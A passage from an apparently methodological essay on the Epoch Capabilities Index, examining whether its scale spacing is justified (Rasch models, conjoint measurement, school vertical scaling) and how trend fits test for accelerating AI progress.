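| One general ability plus one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

One general ability separates right answers from wrong ones 90% of the time, and adding a separate ability for each benchmark halves the remaining errors. Six unrelated abilities predict individual answers well but fit the correlations between benchmarks worst, because they treat success on one benchmark as unrelated to success on another. Six related abilities match those correlations closely but predict held-out answers worst of the four models, a typical sign of overfitting. Replacing one number with several is therefore risky when data are sparse.

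Hardy and colleagues also found that the general ability had a steadier relation to model size than the raw scores did. On a 0-to-1 measure of how consistent the effect of size was across developers, architectures and other conditions, the general ability reached 0.97 and the raw scores 0.53. However, some groups of questions still had correlated errors under every structure, and an increase in size that improved results on one benchmark could come with worse results on another. The 4,000 models are also far from independent, since many are modified copies of a few originals. The leaderboard covers openly available models, so the findings may not carry over to the frontier systems that matter most for the ECI.

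Epoch AI makes a similar case from whole-benchmark scores. It compared how 15 benchmarks rank systems, using pairs of benchmarks with at least five systems in common. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for two in different subjects. In its longer write-up, these two figures are swapped, but they are close either way. Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the benchmarks and the ECI, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of that correlation is automatic, since the ECI is calculated from the benchmarks.

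Time accounts for an unknown part of these correlations. Epoch AI notes that systems released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks that cover a long period. For example, two abilities could be unrelated among systems of the same year, each with a standard deviation of 1 within that year. If the average of each rises by two units a year, the correlation between them over three years of releases is 0.73. The two abilities would look like one general capability only because both improved.

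### How a change of tests can bend the curve

This is harmless as long as all skills improve together, but it becomes a problem when they improve at different speeds and the tests in the index change. Suppose skill at answering questions grows steadily by one unit a year and skill at practical work by two. An old test measures only the first skill, and a new test measures only the second. Testers stop using the old test just as the new one appears, so only the system from year 2 takes both. All slopes are 1, and the scale starts with the first system at 0.

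| Year of release | Question-answering skill | Practical skill | Score on old test | Score on new test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% | not tested | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | not tested | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 73% | 12% | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | not tested | 50% | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | not tested | 88% | 6 |

The index grows by one unit a year until year 2 and by two units a year afterwards, although neither skill's growth rate changed. The single capability reproduces all six scores exactly, so the residuals don't reveal the problem.

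More overlap can fix this case, because the scores don't determine the new test's slope when only one system has taken both tests. If the year 3 system had also taken the old test, it would have scored 88%. Between years 2 and 3, the log-odds would have risen by one on the old test and by two on the new one, and a fit with free slopes would give the new test a slope of 2. The estimated capabilities would become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a straight line.

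Overlap can't help when one skill really does speed up and the other doesn't. Suppose that question answering still grows by one unit a year, while practical skill grows by half a unit a year at first and then by two. If every system takes every test and all slopes are equal, the index rises by roughly the weighted average of the two gains:

| Share of tests on practical work | Early growth per year | Later growth per year | Apparent speed-up |
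|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.875 | 1.25 | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 times |
| 75% | 0.625 | 1.75 | 2.8 times |

All three figures describe the same systems. Choosing between them means deciding how much practical work should count, as choosing the weights in a weighted average does.

Of the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists for the ECI, 14 are older tests with scores from developers' reports, mostly on reading, common sense and general knowledge, such as HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Recent additions such as Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the Remote Labor Index ask systems to carry out longer pieces of work. Benchmark developers respond to what current systems can do, and the essay *General capability* therefore calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models". Randomly dropping benchmarks can't reveal the effect of this change in the kind of test. A better check is to fit the index separately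 on each kind, with its own slopes and the same systems, and see whether the bend appears in both.

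## Judging whether equal distances on the scale mean equal gains

Even if one number per system were enough, the spacing between those numbers would still need to be justified. The ECI can support a claim that progress has sped up only if it is an interval scale, which depends partly on the scores and partly on the logistic formula Epoch AI chose.

### What the logistic curve fixes

Suppose someone replaces every capability C with a new value f(C), keeps the ECI formula, and wants to predict the same scores as before. Each benchmark then needs a new slope α′ and a new difficulty D′ that satisfy, for every value of C,

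$$\alpha'(f(C) - D') = \alpha(C - D)$$

Solving for f(C) gives D′ + (α/α′)(C − D), which is a straight line in C. Only a shift and a change of unit therefore keep the formula intact, and Epoch AI sets both with its two anchors. If we assume the logistic curve, the ECI is an interval scale.

For a single benchmark, the logistic curve is a definition that no set of scores could prove wrong. If WeirdML scores rose with capability along a lopsided curve, stretching the capability scale in some places and squeezing it in others would make the curve exactly logistic. With a second benchmark, the same stretching has to make both curves logistic. With dozens of benchmarks, the logistic assumption becomes a substantial claim that can be tested against the scores. But a scale with quite different spacing can pass the same test.

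### The same scores on a different scale

Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, found that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes in all six sets of test data he had. He called this pattern "unpleasant" and removed it by transforming the ability scale.

The same can be done to the ECI. The frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year, so define a new capability and a new difficulty by

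$$C^* = 2^{C/14}, \qquad D^* = 2^{D/14}$$

The difference C − D is then 14 times the base-2 logarithm of C\*/D\*, and the ECI formula becomes

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{(C^*)^k}{(C^*)^k + (D^*)^k}, \qquad k = \frac{14\,\alpha}{\ln 2} \approx 20.2\,\alpha$$

This formula predicts the same score as the old one for every system on every benchmark. Only the ratio of C\* to D\* matters, so we can divide all the new values by the same number to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 1. This puts GPT-5 at 2.69 and WeirdML's difficulty at 2.14. With WeirdML's k of about 1.6, the new formula gives GPT-5 an expected score of 59%, as the ECI does.

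The next table shows a hypothetical frontier score that starts at 130 and rises 14 points a year. The last two columns use Epoch AI's difficulties and slopes for WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

| Year | ECI | Doubling scale | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 | 23% | 4% |
| 1 | 144 | 2 | 47% | 43% |
| 2 | 158 | 4 | 73% | 93% |
| 3 | 172 | 8 | 89% | 99.6% |

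Progress is steady on the ECI and doubles every year on the new scale. On ARC-AGI it rises quickly and then nearly stops. The textbook chapter *Estimating True Score Distributions* notes that the expected score on a test is also an order-preserving transformation of ability, and a different one for each test, so the score columns belong in the comparison. All four columns rank the systems identically, and each can reproduce the others' predictions with the right formula. A speed-up measured on the ECI could therefore grow, shrink or vanish in another column without any change in the data.

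Neither simplicity nor fit is a reason to prefer the ECI's spacing to the doubling scale's. The ECI's curves all have the same shape once they are shifted and stretched, and the doubling scale's curves do too once they are multiplied by a constant and raised to a power. Both formulas need two numbers per benchmark.

Lord's reason for changing the scale may also apply to the ECI. According to the essay *General capability*, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Lord's remedy would be to stretch the upper part of the scale until slopes no longer rose with difficulty, which would make recent progress look faster. But *General capability* argues that the gains on newer benchmarks may be exaggerated, because these benchmarks test mostly mathematics, coding and reasoning, which suit the newest systems. Which interpretation is right can't be determined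 from the scores.

### The case for equal steps in the Rasch model

If the scores don't determine the spacing of the scale, an argument for equal intervals has to start from what a step means. The Rasch model gives the clearest answer. Because all its questions have equal slopes, a one-unit step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question and at every point on the scale. Linacre and Fisher, who support Rasch measurement, write in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement* that most physical measurement rests on the rule that "one more unit is the same amount extra", and that Rasch measures follow this rule.

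A deeper argument comes from additive conjoint measurement, which Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) explain in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* by contrast with weight. Adding weights has a direct meaning because two lumps of clay joined together weigh the sum of the two. People's abilities can't be joined in this way, and psychologists once concluded that they could never do better than ordinal scales. In 1964 Luce and Tukey showed that joining isn't necessary, because the order of the entries in a two-way table can be enough to establish an interval scale.

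For AI, the rows of such a table are systems, the columns are tasks or benchmarks, and each cell contains a success rate. The theory concerns whether some order-preserving transformation turns every cell into the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. In the Rasch model, the transformation is the log-odds, the row number is the system's capability, and the column number is the benchmark's easiness, which is the negative of its difficulty.

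Such a table must meet two testable conditions. The first, monotonicity, requires the benchmarks to have the same order of difficulty for every system, and the systems to have the same order of performance on every benchmark. The second, double cancellation, concerns distances, and an invented table illustrates it.

| System | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
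| X | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Y | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Z | 80% | 65% | 45% |

The table meets the monotonicity condition, since every row falls from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom. For double cancellation, the reasoning has three steps:

1. Y scores higher on the hard benchmark (25%) than X does on the medium one (20%). If scores depend only on capability minus difficulty, the distance from X to Y must be larger than the distance from medium to hard.
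2. Z scores higher on the medium benchmark (65%) than Y does on the easy one (60%), so the distance from Y to Z must be larger than the distance from easy to medium.
3. Adding the two, the distance from X to Z must be larger than the distance from easy to hard, so Z should score higher on the hard benchmark than X does on the easy one.

But Z scores 45% on the hard benchmark and X scores 50% on the easy one. If the slopes are equal, no choice of capabilities and difficulties can reproduce even the order of these nine scores, whatever curve connects them to the scores. If Z had scored 55% on the hard benchmark, the table would have passed the test.

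The check uses only which scores are higher, but it supports conclusions about which distances are larger. As more systems and benchmarks are included, fewer spacings are consistent with these comparisons. A Rasch scale that passed the check would have evidence for its intervals that doesn't depend on assuming the logistic curve.

### How real test data do on these conditions

Perline and colleagues applied the conditions to two sets of human data. The first recorded nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released American prisoners, such as whether a parole had ever been revoked. These facts came from a table that the United States Board of Parole used in its decisions. The second set came from a test of 1,094 Danish military recruits that Rasch had used to illustrate his model. In both analyses, each row of the data table was a group of people with the same total score.

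| | Parole data | Recruits' test |
|---|---|---|
| Double-cancellation checks that failed | 24% | 11% |
| Remaining departure from additivity ("stress") | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Correlation between Rasch abilities and those from a free search | 0.997 | 0.990 |

The first row covers only the more demanding direction of the check, and the second uses a measure on which 20% already suggests a poor fit. The recruits' test failed far less often than the parole data, but an earlier experiment on how loud sounds seem had failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. Perline and colleagues could not say how many failures chance alone would produce, so 11% is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail. Even a clear pass wouldn't prove that a table is additive, since some non-additive tables meet both conditions. In 2014 the psychometrician Benjamin Domingue addressed the problem of chance with a Bayesian procedure that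 imposes the order conditions while it estimates the success rates.

The correlations in the last row support log-odds, but less strongly than a value of 0.99 suggests. Perline and colleagues ran a computer program that searches order-preserving transformations for the one that makes the table most nearly additive. The program does not use the logistic curve, yet the abilities it produced lay almost on a straight line when plotted against the Rasch ones. However, the parole analysis had only eight groups of people, and the whole numbers from 1 to 8 correlate at 0.98 with their squares, even though steady growth on the first scale would look like strong acceleration on the second.

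In the parole data, the standard Rasch fit statistic for the whole table was good, and eight of the nine items looked acceptable individually. But when Perline and colleagues tested whether the item difficulties were the same for people with low and high scores, they rejected this for six of the nine. A scale can predict scores well on average even though its item difficulties differ between low and high scorers, and such differences would distort its distances.

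Measurement of this kind assigns numbers to relations that people can observe, such as one lump of clay outweighing another. The psychologist Andrew Kyngdon argued that the Rasch model doesn't start from any such relations, so psychometricians are wrong to call it an instance of this kind of measurement. Borsboom and Zand Scholten replied in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008). They conceded that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint measurement, but maintained that it could in principle, depending on what one accepts as an observed relation. They considered this an open philosophical question. The online textbook *Measurement Theory* notes that taking the critics seriously would force large changes on psychology and might slow research considerably.

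Judging this is hard partly because nobody can observe a person's probability of answering a question correctly. Perline and colleagues point out that one would have to ask the same person the same question many times and get independent answers, which is impossible because people remember. AI systems can be tested this way because they can start each attempt with no memory of the last, and METR already runs each system on each task about eight times. But Truong and Koyejo observe that systems are often deterministic at temperature 0, where they always choose their most probable output. Repeated attempts at a question would then all succeed or all fail, and a success rate of 60% could only describe a group of questions.

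Even a perfect Rasch scale would leave open whether equal gains are equal increases in the odds of success or equal multiples of them. Write S for the exponential of a system's capability and T for the exponential of a question's difficulty. The odds of success are then S divided by T. Doubling S doubles the odds on every question, and a system with an S of zero never succeeds, so S has a clear unit and a true zero. On CAISI's Rasch scale, where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in odds, systems at 800, 1000 and 1200 are equally spaced in points. Their odds on any given question are in the ratio 1 to 3.2 to 10, so the second step adds about three times as much to the odds as the first. The S scale and the point scale describe the same evidence, and each has a plain meaning under the Rasch model.

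### Why the ECI can't use this argument

Because the ECI's slopes differ across benchmarks, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 (e^0.8) on WeirdML and about 8.2 (e^2.1) on ARC-AGI. A system would need to gain about 26 points to multiply its odds on WeirdML by 8.2. On WinoGrande, with the slope estimated in 2025, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

The fitted curves also break the monotonicity condition. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes, so their curves cross. Systems below the crossing should score lower on ARC-AGI, and systems above it should score lower on WeirdML. No additive table can represent this reversal, even without chance errors.

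Epoch AI could in theory keep only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. But under the model it fits, about a third of slopes are expected to lie outside the range from 0.6 to 1.6 times the typical slope, and each discarded benchmark removes links between early and late systems. Followers of Rasch would accept this loss because they think items with different slopes don't measure the same thing. Truong and Koyejo take a middle position, in which the evaluator tests whether a Rasch-like model fits and moves to a more complex one if it doesn't. A more complex model is hard to avoid when the items are whole benchmarks chosen from many fields.

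There is still a sense in which equal ECI gains are equal. If we average the predicted log-odds of a system over all B benchmarks in the index, we get

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \alpha_b(C - D_b) = \bar{\alpha}\,C - \text{constant}$$

where ᾱ is the average slope. Each ECI point therefore adds the same amount, ᾱ, to the average log-odds. In an index made up of only WeirdML and ARC-AGI, ᾱ would be 0.145, and 10 points would add 1.45 to the average whether they took a system from 130 to 140 or from 170 to 180.

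Equal ECI gains do correspond to equal gains in average log-odds, but this depends on predictions that nobody can check. Between ECI 170 and 180, the expected ARC-AGI score rises only from 99.4% to 99.93%, yet that rise accounts for almost three-quarters of the gain in average log-odds. The average also gives every benchmark equal weight, and its slope changes whenever Epoch AI adds or removes one. ECI gains are therefore equal in a sense defined by the logistic formula and a particular list of benchmarks.

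### A straight line fits almost equally well

The formula would have a stronger claim if the data clearly preferred it to the alternatives. Ho and colleagues tested one alternative, a clipped straight line:

$$\text{expected score} = \alpha_b(C_m - D_b), \text{ limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

Here D_b is the capability at which the score starts to rise from zero, and the score then rises at a constant rate until it reaches 100%. Ho and colleagues compared the two curves with tenfold cross-validation, in which they fitted each curve to nine-tenths of the scores, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every score once.

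The clipped line fit slightly better than the logistic curve on R² (0.868 against 0.864) and typical error (9.7 against 9.9 percentage points), while AIC and BIC slightly favoured the logistic curve. AIC and BIC combine closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Both curves had 253 parameters, so the penalty made no difference. The logistic curve may be the more natural choice, but the scores are not enough to establish that.

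On a clipped line, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%, but on a logistic curve it takes about three times as much, because the log-odds rise by 1.21 instead of 0.41. The curves agree fairly well in the middle of a benchmark's range, so the choice of curve should have little effect on an index's spacing as long as the middle ranges of neighbouring benchmarks overlap.

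Suppose that three benchmarks, easy, medium and hard, all have a slope of 1, and that the frontier system scores 50% on the easy one in the first year, the medium one in the second and the hard one in the third. One system links the easy and medium benchmarks by scoring 80% and 20% on them, and another links the medium and hard benchmarks by scoring 95% and 5%. The table shows how far apart each curve would place the points at which systems score 50% on the two benchmarks in each pair.

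| Curve | Distance from easy to medium | Distance from medium to hard | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.77 | 5.89 | 2.1 times |
| Clipped line | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 times |

The choice of curve affects the size of a change but not its direction. It affects an index most where benchmarks overlap only near the ceiling of one and the floor of the next, as GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME do.

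Ho and colleagues compared how well the curves predict scores, but not the growth rates they imply. The essay *General capability* treats the choice of curve as a minor issue because it would change the gaps between neighbouring systems but leave the broad trend much the same. It supports this with a correlation of about 0.97 between the ECI and the plain ranking of systems by ECI. But the example of the whole numbers and their squares shows that two series can be this highly correlated and still grow very differently. Any increasing curve would preserve the broad upward trend, but the choice of curve can change the size of one year's gain relative to another's.

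### What happened in school testing

School testers have faced the same problem for decades. Pupils in third and eighth grade take different tests, and test publishers place all the tests on one scale by having neighbouring grades answer some of the same questions. This procedure, called vertical scaling, is the closest counterpart to the ECI in human testing. Schools can use it to examine whether children learn more in some years than in others, and whether weak pupils catch up or fall further behind.

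An older method of building such scales, developed by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s, assumes that ability within each age group follows a bell curve. It converts the share of the group that passes a question into a position on that curve. The spacing of the scale therefore depends on an assumption about pupils, rather than on an assumption about questions as in item response theory.

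In 1986 Wendy Yen, of the test publisher CTB/McGraw-Hill, described how the spread between weak and strong pupils grew from grade to grade on scales built with Thurstone's method but shrank on scales built with item response theory. Testers call the shrinking spread "scale shrinkage", and they disagreed about whether pupils' abilities really converged or the method produced the effect.

The gap between weak and strong readers can shrink or grow depending on the scale. Suppose a weak and a strong reader in third grade score 1 and 3, and a weak and a strong reader in eighth grade score 5 and 6.5. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5. If the tester raises 2 to the power of each score, the four scores become 2, 8, 32 and about 90.5, and the gap grows from 6 to about 58.5. The order of the four pupils is the same on both scales, so we can't tell from their answers whether the weak readers are catching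 up.

Yen had suggested a possible cause of shrinkage the year before. Questions for higher grades are often more complex and draw on more skills at once, and fitting a single ability to them may compress the upper part of the scale. AI benchmarks have similarly moved from short questions to long tasks that combine many skills. The same mechanism in the ECI would make the index understate recent gains, while tests that suit the newest systems would make it overstate them. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

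The choice of scale also matters for public policy. Many studies had found that the gap in reading scores between black and white American children grows from kindergarten to third grade. In 2013 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang applied plausible transformations to the test scores in two national surveys, changing the spacing between scores but not their order. Such transformations reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. The question of whether a gap grew between two dates has the same form as the question of whether AI progress sped up.

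Another economist, Dale Ballou, examined the use of test scales to rate teachers and schools by their pupils' gains. He concluded in 2009 that it is difficult to confirm that a test meets the conditions for an interval scale. He added that even a test that meets them may not measure achievement in the sense people care about, since some of the resulting scales look implausible. As an alternative, he used only the order of pupils' scores, which changed the ratings noticeably. Anyone who prefers the usual ratings therefore has to believe that equal distances on the scale mean equal gains.

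Testers had much better data for these disputes than Epoch AI has for the ECI. A school test can have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, all answering at about the same time. The ECI covers a few dozen benchmarks and a few hundred systems, and most combinations of system and benchmark have no score. The ECI's data are therefore unlikely to settle a question that the larger data sets left open.

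### Whether a useful convention is enough

*General capability* makes the broadest case against interpreting distances on any of these scales. It separates measurement into two steps, first from the raw result to the quantity being measured, and then from that quantity to the thing people care about. If one pupil gets 6 questions out of 10 right and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. The two steps preserve order if they are roughly reliable, but they preserve distances only if both are almost exact.

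The essay illustrates the second step with football. Running speed has a ratio scale, and faster players are better footballers, other things being equal, but footballing ability doesn't increase in proportion to speed. Similarly, a Rasch scale for AI would have equal steps in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but the relation between those log-odds and general capability could be almost any increasing curve. On this view the ECI has both problems, since its steps are not equal in the odds on individual benchmarks and benchmark performance is not the same thing as general capability.

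The essay also argues that the ECI can separate changes in systems from changes in tests only because it assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape. Suppose AI progress slowed while new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of difficulty. Scores on them would still rise quickly, and a chart of scores would look like steady progress. Given the shared shape, the fit can account for this by assigning those benchmarks steeper slopes. Mokken scaling, a looser method, assumes only that the curves rise with capability, and the data then determine the order of the systems but not their spacing.

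A scale can be useful before anyone has proved that its intervals are equal. Thermometers are the standard example. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so equal steps on an early mercury thermometer did not exactly match equal steps on an alcohol one. People used both anyway, and physicists gradually improved the instruments and the theory until they had a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular liquid. The ECI could be like an early thermometer, with a stated convention that later work will refine.

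The comparison with thermometers supports the sceptics in one respect, because different thermometers gave slightly different readings, while the main measures of AI progress produce curves of different shapes. The frontier has risen roughly linearly on the ECI but exponentially on METR's scale of hours of human work, so whether growth looks steady or explosive depends on the scale chosen.

For many purposes, however, the spacing doesn't matter. Ho and colleagues argue that many applications don't need an intuitive interpretation of the capability score. For example, estimating how many months one developer is behind another requires only the date when the leader reached the follower's present level, and changing the scale doesn't change that date as long as the order of scores is preserved. CAISI made this kind of comparison when it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like a system about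 eight months older.

The same is true of the question of how much less computing power developers need each year to train a system of a given capability, which Ho and colleagues studied. One of their methods groups systems of nearly equal capability and looks for later systems that used less computing power than earlier ones in the same group. This method depends very little on the spacing of the scale, and its result is a reduction in computing power, which has a meaning independent of the scale. But the data are sparse, and the estimated yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. Ho and colleagues consider the method quite unreliable.

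Their preferred method does use distances. It assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power F used in training:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here b represents the quality of the training methods, and k represents how much capability extra computing power adds. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, which implies that ten times as much computing power adds about 0.39 of their units, or 9 ECI points. With this estimate, the computing power required to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction.

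A straight-line relation like this doesn't show that the ECI's spacing is the right one. Scientists often prefer the scale on which a law takes its simplest form, but on the doubling scale the same relation is a power law, in which ten times as much computing power multiplies capability by about 1.6. Power laws are as simple as straight lines, and they are common in physics. The ECI's convention is reasonable, and it gives researchers a fixed way to compare one year's gain with another's. A claim that the gains have grown is made within that convention, and it becomes more credible if it also holds under other spacings that a sceptic would accept.

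## Fitting a trend and testing for acceleration

Published growth rates for the ECI frontier range from about 6 to about 16 points a year because the analyses cover different periods, count different systems and fit different curves. Their steps are much the same: choosing the frontier, fitting a line with or without a bend, comparing the slopes, and checking whether the result holds when the data change.

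### Picking the frontier

A system belongs to the frontier if it scored higher on release than every earlier system. This rule leaves out small, cheap models, which would lower the trend whenever developers released a lot of them. In data on 149 systems from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI found 17 frontier systems, from DeepMind's Gopher to Gemini 3 Pro.

The first system in any dataset sets a record by default, so the start date matters. Epoch AI's standard data begin in 2023, and the best system in the first weeks is Meta's LLaMA-65B, at 109.7. GPT-4 came out 18 days later and scored 126.2. Counting LLaMA-65B would add a 16.5-point jump to the early trend, even though OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was already a year old and scores about 118.6 in the longer dataset. Epoch AI therefore starts its most recent trend at GPT-4, which it judges to be the first genuine frontier system in the standard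 data.

### A straight line and a bent one

Ho and colleagues first fitted a single straight line to the frontier and got 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. In ECI points, that is about 13 a year. They then fitted a line with one bend:

$$\text{frontier}(t) = a + b\,\min(t - t_0, 0) + c\,\max(t - t_0, 0)$$

Here t₀ is the date of the bend, a is the frontier score on that date, and b and c are the yearly pace before and after it. A computer tries many dates for t₀ and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. For the 2025 data, the best date was in April 2024. The pace was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for calling a change in pace an acceleration.

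Epoch AI repeated the exercise on its 17 record-setters, trying 5,000 dates, and found almost the same bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. A single straight line fitted to the same data rises by 10.9 points a year. The bent line should fit better because it has more parameters, so Epoch AI compared the two with AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters.

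| | Straight line | Bent line |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Typical miss | 3.7 points | 2.9 points |
| AIC (lower is better) | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The AIC gap of 5.2 corresponds to an evidence ratio of about 13.5 in favour of the bend, and the BIC gap to a ratio of 5.7. Both ratios probably overstate the evidence. AIC and BIC penalise the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, but a search over 5,000 dates has many chances to find one that fits the noise.

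Epoch AI also resampled its dataset with replacement and refitted the bent line to each new sample. The middle 90% of the slopes were 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it. The speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date of the bend from March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore favour some speed-up fairly clearly but give little indication of whether it was modest or large.

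### How much rests on a few early systems

Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the bend, and four of those came out within just over three months, from December 2021 to March 2022. Epoch AI warns that scores this old are uncertain. Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and NVIDIA system from January 2022, has a score of 110.0 with a 90% interval from 93.9 to 127.2.

Refitting the bent line to Epoch AI's published values, with the bend held at 8 April 2024, shows how much these four systems matter:

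| Change to the data | Pace before | Pace after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 times |
| Every system older than GPT-4 scores 5 points lower | 10.6 | 15.2 | 1.4 times |
| Every system older than GPT-4 scores 14 points lower | 14.7 | 14.8 | none |
| Remove the four oldest record-setters | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6 times |

The third row is an extreme case, but each of the four has an interval that reaches at least 14 points below its published score. Their errors could also be in the same direction, since systems of that age were mostly tested on the same few benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions do not change substantially without the data from before 2023. The bend remains and gets sharper. The pace after April 2024 hardly changes in any row, so nearly all the uncertainty about the size of the speed-up comes from uncertainty about how slow the early period was.

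### Lucky record-setters

Every score contains some error, and a system is more likely to set a record if its error is positive. Suppose several equally capable systems come out at about the same time, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what the interval for Claude Fable 5 implies. On average, the highest of two scores will be 1.1 points too high, and the highest of ten will be 3.1 points too high.

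A constant exaggeration would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope. It would make the line steeper only if it grew over time, for instance because more companies now compete at the frontier. Going from two rivals to ten over three years would add about 0.7 points a year to the slope. That could account for about a tenth of the difference between the early and late pace, which is about 7 points a year.

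A single early score that is too high by luck can distort the trend more. A record stands until another system beats it, so the inflated score creates a plateau, followed by what looks like a burst of progress. GPT-4 may be such a case. In the September 2026 data, the March 2023 version scores 126.2 and the June 2023 version scores 121.9. The update may have made the system worse, or the two versions may have taken different tests. If 121.9 is closer to the truth for both, the pace from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 6.4 points a year instead of 3.0.

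One way to guard against this bias is to choose the systems without looking at their scores. Epoch AI did this in a 2026 report by also fitting the trend to the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. In two other versions, it gave every calendar day equal weight, because otherwise a developer that releases systems more often seems to progress faster. Its broad conclusions were the same in every version.

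### How often the test gives a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew whether a speed-up had happened. In a typical simulation, 600 systems came out over ten years, with capability rising in a straight line until 2027 and faster afterwards. Thirty benchmarks grew harder at a steady pace. Each system took a random quarter of them, and the simulation dropped scores too close to 0% or 100%. They then fitted the index and the bent line to the remaining scores, and counted a speed-up as detected if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

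With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all systems sped up. Larger speed-ups took almost as long to detect. Noise had a much larger effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. False alarms are common because the fit can place the bend close to the end of the data, where a few records determine the second slope. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a new record arrives every two months, and only the last three records come after the bend. If the first of those three is 2.3 points too low and the last is 2.3 points too high, the pace seems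 to have doubled.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common real speed-ups are. Suppose someone checks the index on 100 occasions, and the pace has doubled on 20 of them. Even if the method catches all 20, it will also raise about 30 false alarms on the other 80, so only 40% of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

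The simulated data were also easier to model than real data, because each system had a single capability, the response curves were logistic, and the tests were chosen at random. However, the 38% does not apply directly to the April 2024 bend, because more than two years of later records now support the steeper slope.

### Eight curves and four measures

A bent line can fit the data better than a straight one even if the real curve has no bend, because a bent line also follows a smooth upward curve more closely. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not tried a smooth exponential. It tried one a few months later in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight curves.

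| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning systems, one for the rest | Can jump and change slope between the groups |
| Line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether to include the bend | Changes once or never |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
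| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Keeps rising, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·eᶜᵗ | Grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date t₀ |

Reasoning systems work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI admits the label is imprecise. Over the same few months, developers also began using much more computing power to produce each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts.

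To compare the curves for the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to June 2024, predicted later scores, then added one more system and repeated the process. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months. It also checked whether leaving out a single observation, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve performed best.

Epoch AI did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices it built itself, one from individual mathematics questions on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and one from WeirdML's programming tasks. Three of the four showed a clear speed-up compared with a straight line, and the two separate lines predicted best across these three. Reasoning systems made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For any single measure, however,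 several of the other upward-curving formulas did about as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

The two-line curve relies partly on hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning systems to fit a separate line to. The three measures that agree are also not fully independent, since the ECI already includes most of the mathematics benchmarks.

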